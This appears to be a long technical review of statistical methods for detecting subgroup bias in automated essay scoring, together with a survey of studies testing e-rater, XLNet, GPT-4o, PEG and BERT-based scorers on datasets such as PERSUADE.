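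With 50 students, the margin of error is ±0.20, twice the usual 0.10 threshold for flagging a gap. If the model under-scored these students by 0.10, five out of six tests would find no significant difference. Comparing the observed gap with the threshold, without testing for significance, is also unreliable. In a group of 50, a model with no gap would exceed 0.10 by chance about a third of the time, and a model with a gap of 0.15 would fall below the threshold about 30% of the time. Comparing two groups is even less precise, with a margin of ±0.28 for 50 students in each.

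Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, measured how many essays it takes to detect bias in practice. They compared five open-weight language models with human scores, adding five essays at a time until the 95% interval for the average error excluded zero. Llama-3.1-70B marked the grammar of English learners about one point too low on a five-point scale, which took only five essays to detect. On another collection its average error was only −0.05 points, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. The formula above, with the spread of those scores, gives about 1,100. These figures cover all writers together, but a subgroup with the same bias and spread would need as many essays. The smallest figures are probably too low, because checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant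 result raises the risk of a false positive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests for audits in which the data arrive gradually.

Some evaluations are too small to produce subgroup results. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), researchers had GPT-4 score responses from the GRE, the TOEFL and the Praxis tests for teachers, but had too few to analyse any subgroup. They said that without more evidence they would keep using ETS's e-rater, which agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did, and they asked in particular for evidence on language and ethnic groups.

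### Showing that a gap is small

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, which the tester rejects only if the data provide strong evidence against it. A small sample rarely provides such evidence, so a developer can pass by testing few students. Huang and Hooker (2026) make this criticism of insurance and lending audits in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They recommend equivalence testing, which Schuirmann introduced in 1987 to show that two versions of a drug are equivalent.

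The tester first states the largest acceptable gap, say 0.10. The starting assumption is now that the true gap is at least that large in either direction. The tester runs two one-sided tests, one of the assumption that the gap is −0.10 or lower and one of the assumption that it is +0.10 or higher, and declares the gap acceptably small only if the tester can reject both. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

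Huang and Hooker sort results into Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information. The table shows these verdicts for four invented groups. A result is a Fail when its whole interval lies beyond the limit.

| Students | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.12 | No | Insufficient information |
| 100 | −0.15 | −0.27 to −0.03 | Yes | Insufficient information |
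| 1,000 | −0.05 | −0.09 to −0.01 | Yes | Pass |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | −0.20 to −0.12 | Yes | Fail |

A significance test would flag the gap for the 1,000 students, which is demonstrably small, but not the gap for the group of 50, even though the tester knows almost nothing about how large that gap is.

This test requires a larger sample. With a limit of 0.10, a model cannot pass for a group of 135 or fewer students, because the interval would be too wide even if the observed gap were zero. A model with no true gap needs about 430 students in the group for an 80% chance of passing. Since a fair model can fail a limit on the standardized mean difference, it makes more sense to limit the difference among students with the same true score. Huang and Hooker want auditors to make these choices before they see the data.

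Some tests that allow a tolerance still require proof that a gap is too large, rather than proof that it is acceptably small. One test in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) assumes that a group's gap is within the acceptable range and flags the group only if the data show otherwise, so it will seldom flag a small group. That may suit a regulator who has to prove a violation before acting. Before a system is in use, it seems more reasonable to make the developer show that the gap is small, because the developer decides how many students to test.

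### A hundred comparisons

Testing ten groups on ten essay questions involves 100 comparisons. If the model is fair in all of them, about five will still be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is over 99% if the comparisons are independent.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 100 would need a p-value below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction has a looser aim, which is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. For m comparisons and a rate of 5%, the tester takes four steps:

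1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give rank i a threshold of 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is no larger than its threshold.
4. Flag that comparison and all those with smaller p-values.

In this invented example there are ten comparisons, and the four that the table leaves out all have p-values of 0.20 or more.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
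|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Flag | Flag | – |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Flag | Flag | – |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | Flag | – | – |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | Flag | – | – |

Rank 3 just misses its own threshold but still gets a flag, because rank 4 meets its threshold.

Every correction causes testers to miss some real disparities. If a group of 200 students has a true gap of 0.15, a single uncorrected test has an 85% chance of detecting it, but a Bonferroni correction for 100 comparisons cuts that to 32%. For a group of 50, the same correction cuts the chance from 32% to 2%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction misses fewer real disparities, but it is almost as strict as Bonferroni when hardly any other gaps are real.

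Small groups therefore lose most from a correction meant to spare developers false alarms. A false alarm means another round of checks for the developer, while a missed disparity affects students every time the test runs. Testers can reduce both risks by naming a few important comparisons in advance and correcting only for those. They can treat all other comparisons as screening and use new essays to retest any disparities they find.

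Equivalence testing has the opposite problem, because adding groups makes a fair model more likely to fail. A developer who has to show a small gap in all 20 groups needs no correction for multiple comparisons, since the claim fails if any one group fails. But a fair model with an 80% chance of passing in each group has only about a 1% chance of passing in all 20, assuming independent results. To raise the chance of passing in all 20 to 80%, the developer would need about 880 students in every group instead of 430.

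### Learning about one group from the others

With partial pooling, a tester uses the results for all groups to improve the estimate for each one. If a model's gaps are small in 19 groups, a large observed gap in a tiny twentieth group is more likely to be partly luck. Suppose the true gaps vary around zero with a variance of τ², and a group's observed gap has a standard error of SE. The pooled estimate is

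observed gap × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

If τ is 0.08 and two groups, one of 800 students and one of 50, both have an observed gap of −0.20, the pooled estimate is −0.18 for the large group and −0.08 for the small one. The tester can also calculate the probability that the true gap is worse than −0.10, which is over 99% for the large group and about 36% for the small one. The method is called empirical Bayes when the tester estimates τ from the groups' own results instead of assuming a value.

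ETS researchers used the idea for test questions long before anyone applied it to scoring models. Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (1997), in *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach to Mantel-Haenszel*, assumed that the questions' true DIF values follow a bell curve. The journal version gives each question a probability of belonging to each ETS category, from large DIF against the focal group to large DIF in its favour. Its estimates were more stable than conventional ones, especially in small samples.

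Zwick, Thayer and Lewis (2000), in *Using Loss Functions for DIF Detection*, added loss functions, which specify how serious a false alarm is relative to a miss. If a miss is three times as serious, it makes sense to flag any group with more than a 25% probability of an unacceptable gap. The group of 50 above, with a probability of 36%, would then be flagged, but not if the two errors were equally serious. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, published online in the *Journal of Educational and Behavioral Statistics* in December 2025, applies empirical Bayes and loss functions to machine scores. Its abstract describes the method as more robust to small samples than traditional tests.

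Better flagging rules could also let testers analyse groups they now leave out. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for flagging large DIF often missed it even in large samples. With improved rules, ETS could probably lower its minimum sample sizes, and combining data from several administrations of a test would allow more analyses.

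A serious weakness of partial pooling is that it assumes the groups are similar enough for one to be informative about another. A scorer might penalise deaf students whose first language is a sign language, for reasons that affect nobody else. The other groups' results would then reveal little about these students, yet the formula would still reduce their gap from −0.20 to −0.08. With only six or seven groups, the estimate of τ is also rough. *Reasonable uncertainty* (2025), which examines empirical Bayes methods for detecting discrimination, found that some empirical results did not hold up once it allowed for sampling error. It is safer to report the raw gap and its interval next to the pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much pooling has changed the gap.

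### Schools and essay questions

The calculations so far treat every student as an independent observation. Students at one school share teachers and habits of writing, so a model may make similar errors on their essays. If each school contributes m students and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two students at the same school, the variance of the group's average error grows by a factor known as the design effect:

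1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 800 students from 40 schools and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 800 essays carry about as much information as 410 independent ones. The loss is smaller when the groups being compared attend the same schools, because some of what the students share cancels out.

Essay questions cause a harder problem because a test has so few of them. In Johnson and McCaffrey's reading assessment, the gaps between groups were small on two questions and much larger on the third. Suppose a group's true gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.08. A tester who has tried four questions can estimate the average gap on future questions to within about ±0.08 at best, however many students answered, and needs more questions to narrow that margin.

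Testers can account for clustering with a multilevel model, which separately estimates how much errors vary between schools, between questions and between students. They can also resample whole schools instead of individual students when they calculate a confidence interval.

Standard errors can also be wrong when a tester regresses machine scores on student group. Many scoring models, like most pricing algorithms, always give the same output for the same input. Huang and Hooker point out that the scatter around the regression line then comes from the line's poor fit, whereas the usual formula assumes random error. In their analysis of premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois, correcting the formula changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, raising some and lowering others. Ordinary statistical software can calculate the robust standard errors they recommend.

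### Black girls with disabilities

A model can seem fair to Black students, girls and students with disabilities when each group is checked separately, but still be unfair to Black girls with disabilities. Suppose that 15% of students are Black, half are girls and 15% have a disability, and that these characteristics are unrelated. If the model scores Black girls with disabilities 0.30 standard deviations too low and scores everyone else correctly, the average gap is only about −0.02 for Black students, −0.02 for students with disabilities and −0.01 for girls, so a tester who checked only those three groups would miss the problem.

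Measuring performance directly for a combination of characteristics requires a very large sample. A sample of 10,000 students would include about 112 Black girls with disabilities, which gives a margin of error of ±0.13. If a tenth of those girls were also English language learners, there would be about 11 of them, and the margin would be about ±0.42. Combining seven racial categories with sex, disability, language status and low income makes 112 groups, many with only a few students.

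Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for a disparity in decisions to be detectable. If a model gives 30% of all people an unfavourable decision, at least six people in a group of 10 must receive one for the difference to be significant. If the overall rate is 90%, even a group whose members all receive unfavourable decisions needs at least 35 members. Ferrara and colleagues also tested models on census and criminal-justice data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group, a fixed limit of 0.1 on disparity led to a finding of unfairness in about half the splits. In a large group, the same limit missed a disparity that was statistically clear. Their own test adjusts to the group's size and uses a Bayesian calculation for small groups, which avoids many false alarms. It still starts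 from the assumption of no disparity, so it usually won't flag a very small group.

A multilevel model can also handle sparse combinations. The tester models the gap for each combination as the sum of effects for race, sex and disability, plus a term particular to that combination, and shrinks that last term towards zero. The estimate for Black girls with disabilities then draws on data from Black girls without disabilities and from other girls with disabilities. With 112 students in the group, their own results still influence the estimate. With 11, the estimate is little more than the sum of the separate effects, so it would largely miss a disparity particular to that combination, which is what the analysis was meant to find.

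### Searching for groups nobody named

A tester may also not know which combinations to examine. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapted a method for finding DIF into a search for groups on which a model performs differently. The recommended version works as follows:

1. Calculate the error M − H for each essay and subtract the average error.
2. Sort the essays by one characteristic, such as the writer's age, and keep a running total of the errors. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. If the model under-scores younger students, the total falls until their essays run out and then climbs back, and the turning point marks the age at which the gap begins.
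3. Do the same for every characteristic, with a Bonferroni correction, and split the essays at the turning point for the characteristic with the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat the search within each part until no split is significant or the parts are too small.

A second running total, of squared errors, identifies groups whose scores are more erratic. Debelak separates the two problems because they need different fixes. A model that consistently marks non-native speakers down may need a change to its training objective, while one that scores some of them accurately and others arbitrarily probably needs more of their essays.

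Debelak tested FairTree on simulated data modelled on essay scoring. In one scenario, the model took 0.35 points off boys' essays on one of two topics and scored all other essays without bias. FairTree found this group in all 200 simulated datasets of 800 essays. It was less reliable with small groups. With a gap of 0.25 points and 500 essays, it detected the problem 91% of the time when the minority group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when the group had 50. On the four-point scale used, 0.25 points is about 0.22 standard deviations, more than twice the usual threshold for flagging a difference.

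The rate of false discoveries depends heavily on the search method. FairTree flagged a disparity in at most 5% of datasets that had none. SliceLine, an earlier search program, found nothing at its default setting, even when disparities existed. At a more sensitive setting, it flagged at least one group in 94% of 100-essay datasets with no disparity.

A search can also find a real disparity and attribute it to the wrong characteristic. In another of Debelak's scenarios, boys mostly chose one topic and girls mostly chose another, and the model penalised one of the topics regardless of the student's sex. FairTree always detected a problem, but identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of datasets. A developer who acted on the results from the other datasets might have tried to fix a gender bias that did not exist.

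The simulations also assumed that essays were independent. In real data, essays from one school can resemble each other enough to look like a group on which the model performs worse. Because the search picks the split with the strongest evidence, it also tends to exaggerate the gap. Debelak recommends using FairTree for exploration. Before treating a discovery as real, a tester should measure the gap again on essays not used in the search.

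### Missing and coarse records

None of these methods can find a group that the records do not identify. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented at a conference in March 2026, simulated students' family income and religion because the researchers had not collected them. Simulated labels can show how a language model responds to being told that a writer is poor, but not whether it scores the work of poor students less accurately.

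Testers can also misjudge a gap when some students' ethnicity is not recorded. Suppose that 800 of a group's 1,000 members state their ethnicity, and the model under-scores those 800 by 0.05. If it under-scores the other 200 by 0.30, the true gap for the group is 0.10, twice what the tester measures. Students who leave the question blank may well differ from the rest, for instance because their parents found the form hard to read.

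Broad categories can hide gaps that cancel out. In Gayed's test on TOEFL essays, the model scored Hindi speakers 0.29 standard deviations above the average for their score band and Korean speakers 0.34 below it. Many forms would record both as Asian, and an equal mix of the two would show a gap of only about −0.03. Grouping ages can also obscure where a gap lies. When Debelak added an error to a model's predictions for people under 25 and then recorded ages by decade, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25.

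When data on race are missing, some auditors infer it from names or neighbourhoods. If 80% of the students they label as focal belong to the focal group, and 10% of those they label as reference do too, a true gap of 0.20 will appear as 0.14, assuming the mislabelled students are typical of their true groups. They may not be, since students who live among people of another group may also write more like them. Huang and Hooker had to infer race from postal areas, so they present their insurance results as an illustration of the method, not as findings about any company.

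Privacy law limits how far testers can fill these gaps. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires consent before a school discloses identifiable student records, with exceptions that include some studies done for the school. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless a specific exception applies. A company that sells a scoring model may therefore have essays without knowing anything about the students who wrote them. The school district, which already has the records, could run the comparison itself and send the company only the averages and standard errors. Even then, the district may have to withhold results for a group of five or ten students, because anyone who knew the school could work out who they were.

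## What tests of essay and short-answer scoring have found

Public collections of student writing usually record the writers' race, sex and language status, so most published tests compare those groups. The gaps researchers have found between machine and human scores are mostly small compared with the gaps between groups in the human scores. The direction of the machine-human gaps varies from one system to another, and random error in the human scores could account for several of them.

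### E-rater and memorised paragraphs

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared human scores with ETS's e-rater scores by gender, ethnic group and country, and found the relative advantage for Chinese examinees described earlier. According to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, e-rater tended to score TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. One possible reason is that some candidates had memorised well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed when these were irrelevant to the question, but e-rater gave credit for the structure.

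If that explanation is right, the fault lay in what e-rater measured, and a developer could have reduced it by having the system detect off-topic text. ETS limits the effect of such faults by combining e-rater's scores with human scores in its actual exams. It uses e-rater alone only for practice tests.

### XLNet on the PERSUADE essays

Much of the later work uses PERSUADE, a public collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Each essay has a final human score from 1 to 6, and most records give the writer's sex, race, English learner status, family income and disability status. The essays Badola used also came from this collection.

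In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) used PERSUADE to test XLNet, a neural language model that can process longer texts than BERT. Both work for Cambium Assessment, the company whose engine scores the Texas tests. They trained XLNet on 12,422 essays, used another 3,106 to choose the best version, and tested it on 10,356. The model easily passed the usual overall checks, with a QWK of 0.864 and an SMD of −0.01. On three of the 15 topics the SMD was beyond the 0.15 limit, but one of those had only seven test essays.

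Kwako and Ormerod weighted the essays so that the groups being compared, such as boys and girls, had exactly the same mix of human scores, and then compared their machine scores. XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys with the same human scores, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. Both gaps were statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The estimated gaps for low-income students and English learners were larger, at −0.10 each, but were not significant. No gap was significant on any single topic, although the gender estimate favoured girls on all 14 topics for which the researchers reported one.

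### Could rater error produce these gaps?

Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet magnified the differences in the human scores. But matching students on noisy scores can create the same pattern even for a perfect model.

The reliability of PERSUADE's final scores is probably between 0.745, the published agreement between two raters, and 0.85, the corresponding figure for the average of the two raters' scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, the earlier formula for the false effect gives roughly the gaps in the last column.

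| Comparison | Gap in average human score (points) | Reported gap at the same human score (SD) | Gap from rater error alone (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Black and White | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 to −0.07 |
| Hispanic and White | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
| Asian and White | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Low-income and other | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.09 to −0.16 |
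| English learners and other | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.09 to −0.15 |
| Disabled and other | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.08 to −0.14 |

Rater error could explain nearly all of the girls' advantage and every negative gap in full. It would also explain why the estimates favoured girls on every topic, since human raters generally give girls higher scores. It does not explain the gap between Asian and White students, which Kwako and Ormerod do not report as significant. Raters gave Asian students slightly lower scores on average, so rater error should have produced a tiny gap against them, but XLNet scored them higher.

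This calculation shows that "magnified" is too strong a word, though XLNet could still have some real bias within these ranges. PERSUADE contains only one final score per essay, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much rater error differs by topic or by group.

### What the model's hidden state contains

A scoring model might treat groups differently if it can recognise them. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether XLNet could by examining its hidden state, the numbers it converts an essay into just before calculating the score. They kept the rest of the trained model fixed and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict the writer's group from those numbers. They measured success with kappa, which uses the same scale as QWK.

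Kappa for predicting group membership was below 0.4 for every group on nearly every topic. For comparison, predicting gender from essay length alone gave a kappa of 0.058, and adding word length, number of sentences and a readability score raised it to 0.106. The one strong result was a kappa of 0.75 for English learners on the topic of distance learning. That topic had far more English learners than the others, so the new layer had more examples to learn from.

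Any accurate scorer would contain some of this information, because English learners have lower average scores, so numbers that predict the score also partly predict who is an English learner. Kwako and Ormerod did not control for this, and they say they cannot tell whether XLNet used group information to assign scores. If it did, this would probably pull uncertain scores towards the group's average, as happened when Loukina's team trained a separate speech model for each language.

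Race is also hard to detect in these essays. Badola and colleagues trained a small language model to identify the writer's race, and it was correct for about 52.5% of test essays, compared with about 44% for always guessing "White".

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

Teachers can now have a chatbot score essays by giving it written instructions, without training a model. This is called "zero-shot" scoring when the chatbot sees no scored examples. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) argue that accuracy is only one part of using such systems responsibly. In a June 2024 draft, the same two ETS researchers tested zero-shot scoring with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 13,121 PERSUADE essays. They gave the model the human raters' scoring guide but not the writers' race.

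In the main results, published by The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. GPT-4o's average was about 0.9 points lower than the human average for White, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students (3.2 compared with 4.3). Johnson and Zhang said that the extra penalty was not very large but was too substantial to ignore, and that they did not know its cause.

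Asian American students also had the highest human scores in this sample, and GPT-4o rarely gave high scores. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6. It gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human raters had scored a 5. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only two thirds of a point for each one-point rise in the true score, a group whose average true score was 0.6 points above the overall average would lose 0.2 points more than average, which is about the size of the penalty for Asian American students. Compression of the scale could therefore explain the penalty even if GPT-4o did not react to how Asian American students write. The remedy would then be to recalibrate the scores, perhaps by including a few scored examples in the prompt.

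### Prompted models and language background

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a more detailed prompt, with the scoring criteria, three scored essays and instructions to reason step by step. They averaged the scores from five differently worded versions of the prompt. The 5,592 test essays covered six PERSUADE topics. Overall QWK, a measure of agreement with human scores, was 0.629, well below XLNet's.

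In separate sessions, the researchers asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's gender and whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It answered "uncertain" about gender for 92% of essays, but when it did guess, it was right about 92% of the time. It nearly always guessed language background, and its accuracy averaged 82% across the topics. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o did clearly better than that only on the distance-learning topic, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and it was right for 86% of essays.

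Gender had almost no relation to GPT-4o's scoring errors. Among writers whose language background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, that background accounted for 9.3% of the variation in error after allowing for the human score. Among the other writers, its effect was not significant. The 9.3% figure does not show whether GPT-4o scored non-native writers too high or too low.

The non-native writers whom GPT-4o correctly identifies probably make more visible language errors than those it takes for native speakers, and the native speakers it correctly identifies probably write more fluently than those it misidentifies. Sorting essays by whether the guess was right therefore makes the two language groups more different in how they write, so the results don't show that GPT-4o treats writers differently because it identifies them as non-native. To separate the effect of identity from the effect of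 the writing, researchers have to change the cue to the writer's identity while keeping the essay the same.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three chatbots with PEG, a descendant of Ellis Page's system that now combines more than 800 features with neural networks. The study used 541 essays by American third and fourth graders, about 216 of whom were English learners. Human raters had scored each essay on six traits, for a total of 6 to 30 points. The table shows the chatbots' results with the best of three prompts, which told them to act as an experienced rater and included five scored essays. Asterisks mark significant differences between English learners and other students.

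| System | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students | Extra error for English learners (points) | Variation explained after allowing for human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | +0.69* | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.21 | 1.0%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.35 | 1.6%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.24 | 0.9%* |

Huang and Wilson found that the essay-scoring program PEG made larger errors for English learners than for other students, while the chatbots did not. When they controlled for the human score, only the chatbots showed a difference between the groups, which was small but significant. They measured how large each error was but not whether the score was too high or too low, so neither result shows that any system scored English learners more harshly.

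PEG agreed with the human raters on English learners' essays at least as well as any chatbot did. Its gap between groups looked larger on the first measure partly because it scored other students' essays much better than the chatbots did. The chatbots' apparent advantage on that measure is therefore not a reason to prefer them. A school that chose Gemini because its errors were more evenly spread would get less accurate scores for both groups than it would from PEG.

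### Studies that found little or no bias

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, tested eight versions of a French language model on essays from the TCF, a French proficiency test that people take for purposes including immigration and citizenship. They trained and tested the models on 27,683 essays with at least two ratings each, then tested them on another 961 essays, each rated by nine to 55 people. On those 961 essays, the best version reached a QWK of 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for two raters chosen at random.

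Wilkens and colleagues applied Loukina's three measures and found no bias by gender, by the language candidates used in daily life, or by type of task. The result for the 961 essays is especially useful because rater error could have created almost no false group effect. In the larger set, two raters' scores had a QWK of 0.83. If that is roughly the reliability of one rating, the average of nine ratings has a reliability of about 0.98.

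The evidence is weaker on how small the gaps are. Wilkens and colleagues do not say what size of effect they would have counted as bias, and the 961 essays include few for each of the less common languages. Among the 791 essays in the larger set whose two raters had disagreed by two levels, language accounted for up to 20% of the variation in the size of one model's errors. Such effects appeared in only one of the ten training runs, which suggests that chance played a large part.

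The study also found failures that comparing candidates by gender or language would not reveal. One candidate had typed "è" instead of "e" throughout an essay, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight. A French reader could easily understand the text, but the model made a severe error in scoring it. Other essays had many spelling mistakes but were fluent enough for human raters to place them at an intermediate level, while the model placed them at the lowest. The model might also score candidates with dyslexia too low, but the study did not compare candidates by disability.

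Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Yancey and others, which found that GPT-4's bias in scoring short essays by English learners did not vary significantly by gender or first language. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang of a system that scored elementary-school writing. The system reproduced biases against English learners in the human scores but did not add further bias.

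### When training data are scarce

Guo and colleagues tested whether the make-up of the training data affects bias. They used 21 questions from the eighth-grade California Science Test that ask for short written answers, which raters score 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained four BERT models on the same number of responses: one on responses from English learners only, one on responses from other students only, one on equal numbers from each group, and one on the natural mix, in which about 15% came from English learners. Each question had about 30,000, 1,000 or 200 responses by English learners.

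With 30,000 or 1,000 such responses, the four models did not differ significantly in accuracy, and none significantly changed the gap between the two groups' average scores. With 200, the models' results differed. The table shows the median across the ten questions in that group.

| Source of scores | Accuracy | Gap between other students and English learners (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.49 |
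| Model trained on natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
| Model trained on equal mix | 76% | 0.37 |
| Model trained on other students only | 74% | 0.43 |
| Model trained on English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |

The model trained only on English learners' answers had the smallest gap because it was a poor model. Few English learners earn the top score, so its training data contained few good answers, and it could not reliably distinguish good answers from weak ones. On at least one question its gap was zero, as it would be for a model that gave everyone the same score. Training on the equal mix narrowed the gap by about a quarter without reducing accuracy, but Guo and colleagues could not tell whether the model scored English learners more fairly or just scored everyone else more harshly. They recommend training on the natural mix until there is better evidence.

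Their reassuring results for the larger datasets are less certain. Only five questions had about 1,000 responses from English learners, and with five questions, their statistical test for comparing score gaps cannot give a p-value below 0.06, even if all five gaps move in the same direction. The researchers also measured accuracy for all students together. English learners wrote only about 15% of the test responses, so a model could have become less accurate for them without changing that figure much.

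Guo and colleagues suggest that short science answers depend less on language than essays do, which would leave less room for bias. But the under-scoring that Feser and Tschisgale found in Germany was in short answers to a science question.

### Adding synthetic responses

Some of the same researchers later studied English learners who earn the top score. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, report that these students make up a median of 3.76% of English learners on the California questions and less than 1% of all students. Training minimises the average error over all responses, so each group influences the model in proportion to its size, and the model learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students. If it learns their typical phrasing along with the science, it may under-score English learners who know the science but phrase it differently.

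To study this, Wang and colleagues took five questions with about 200,000 responses each and trained BERT on only 1% of the training data. That left roughly five to 25 top-scoring responses by English learners per question. They then compared the share of each group that got the top score from the model and from human raters:

excess gap = (model's gap in top-score rates) − (human raters' gap in top-score rates)

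The excess gap was positive on all five questions, at 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, making the model's gap 3% to 9% wider than the raters' gap. Random mistakes would normally narrow the gap. Suppose 30% of other students and 5% of English learners deserve the top score, and in both groups the model gives it to 90% of the answers that deserve it and 5% of those that don't. The gap would then fall from 25 points to about 21. A wider gap means that the model's mistakes differed between the two groups. Some of that difference may not reflect bias, because English learners who miss the top score more often deserve a 0 than a 1, and a model is less likely to give the top score by mistake to an answer that deserves a 0.

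Their remedy, BRIDGE, creates artificial top-scoring responses. GPT-4o rewrites the scientific content of another student's top-scoring answer in the style of a real English learner's response. A second model, trained to tell real responses from artificial ones, discards the least convincing. The researchers added 20 of the remaining ones to each training set and compared the result with three alternatives. The table gives the excess gap in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

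| Question | Nothing added | 20 real responses | 20 repeated responses | 20 paraphrases | 20 BRIDGE responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

BRIDGE reduced the excess gap on four questions, and overall accuracy changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Repeating or paraphrasing the few existing responses helped little, presumably because it gave the model almost nothing new to learn. On question 4, every method made the gap slightly worse, including adding real responses. Results often varied as much between training runs as between methods, so the table is weak evidence that artificial responses work better than real ones.

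BRIDGE assumes that researchers can separate what a student knows from how the student writes. In support, Wang and colleagues show that a language model can distinguish English learners' responses from other students' responses with the same score, and they attribute the difference to style. But the scores have only three levels, so responses with the same score may also differ in content. Gayed had the same problem with the broad TOEFL bands. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tests that also measure language skill, as most essay tests do.

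The essays that Badola and colleagues generated for underrepresented racial groups made scoring less lenient overall but did not narrow the differences between groups, possibly because of how the researchers made them. They gave GPT-4 or GPT-4o five real essays with the same score by students of one race, and asked it to guess the race and then write new essays deserving that score. GPT-4 tended to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o tended to guess "White", whichever group had written the examples.

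The best model overall was trained on GPT-4o essays that followed wrong guesses, and it still improved on the original, with a QWK of 0.833 compared with 0.826. Those sets were more than twice as large as the sets with correct guesses, so quantity may have mattered more than style. The researchers also requested equal numbers of essays at all six scores, whereas few real students earn a 1 or a 6. The extra examples at the ends of the scale may have improved scoring for all students, which would fit the fall in SMD for White students. Nobody checked by hand whether the generated essays deserved the requested scores.

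### Where the studies agree

Gender gaps are consistently small. XLNet's gap was 0.06 standard deviations, and rater error could explain most of it. Tests of GPT-4, GPT-4o and the French models found little or no gap. Gaps by language background are larger and less consistent. This is unsurprising because language is often part of what the test measures, and English learners score much lower on average.

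Models trained on human scores also mostly reproduce the group differences in those scores. In PERSUADE, human raters scored English learners 0.66 points lower than other students, or about 0.6 standard deviations, while Kwako and Ormerod found a further gap of 0.10 for XLNet. The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate datasets. Kwako and Ormerod, Johnson and Zhang, Yang, and Badola all used PERSUADE, so any bias its raters shared would affect all four.

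### Why results do not carry over

The results for Asian students and test-takers show how much depends on the system.

| System | Writing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E-rater | TOEFL essays | Higher than human scores for several East Asian countries |
| BERT, from a 2021 competition | Answers about a reading passage | Higher than human scores for Asian Americans |
| Johnson and McCaffrey's letter-pair model | One reading question | 0.11 points above the average pupil with the same true score |
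| XLNet | PERSUADE essays | 0.07 SD above White students with the same human scores |
| GPT-4o without examples | PERSUADE essays | An extra deduction of about 0.2 points |
| Gayed's version of Gemma 3 | TOEFL essays | East Asian writers below European writers in the same score band |

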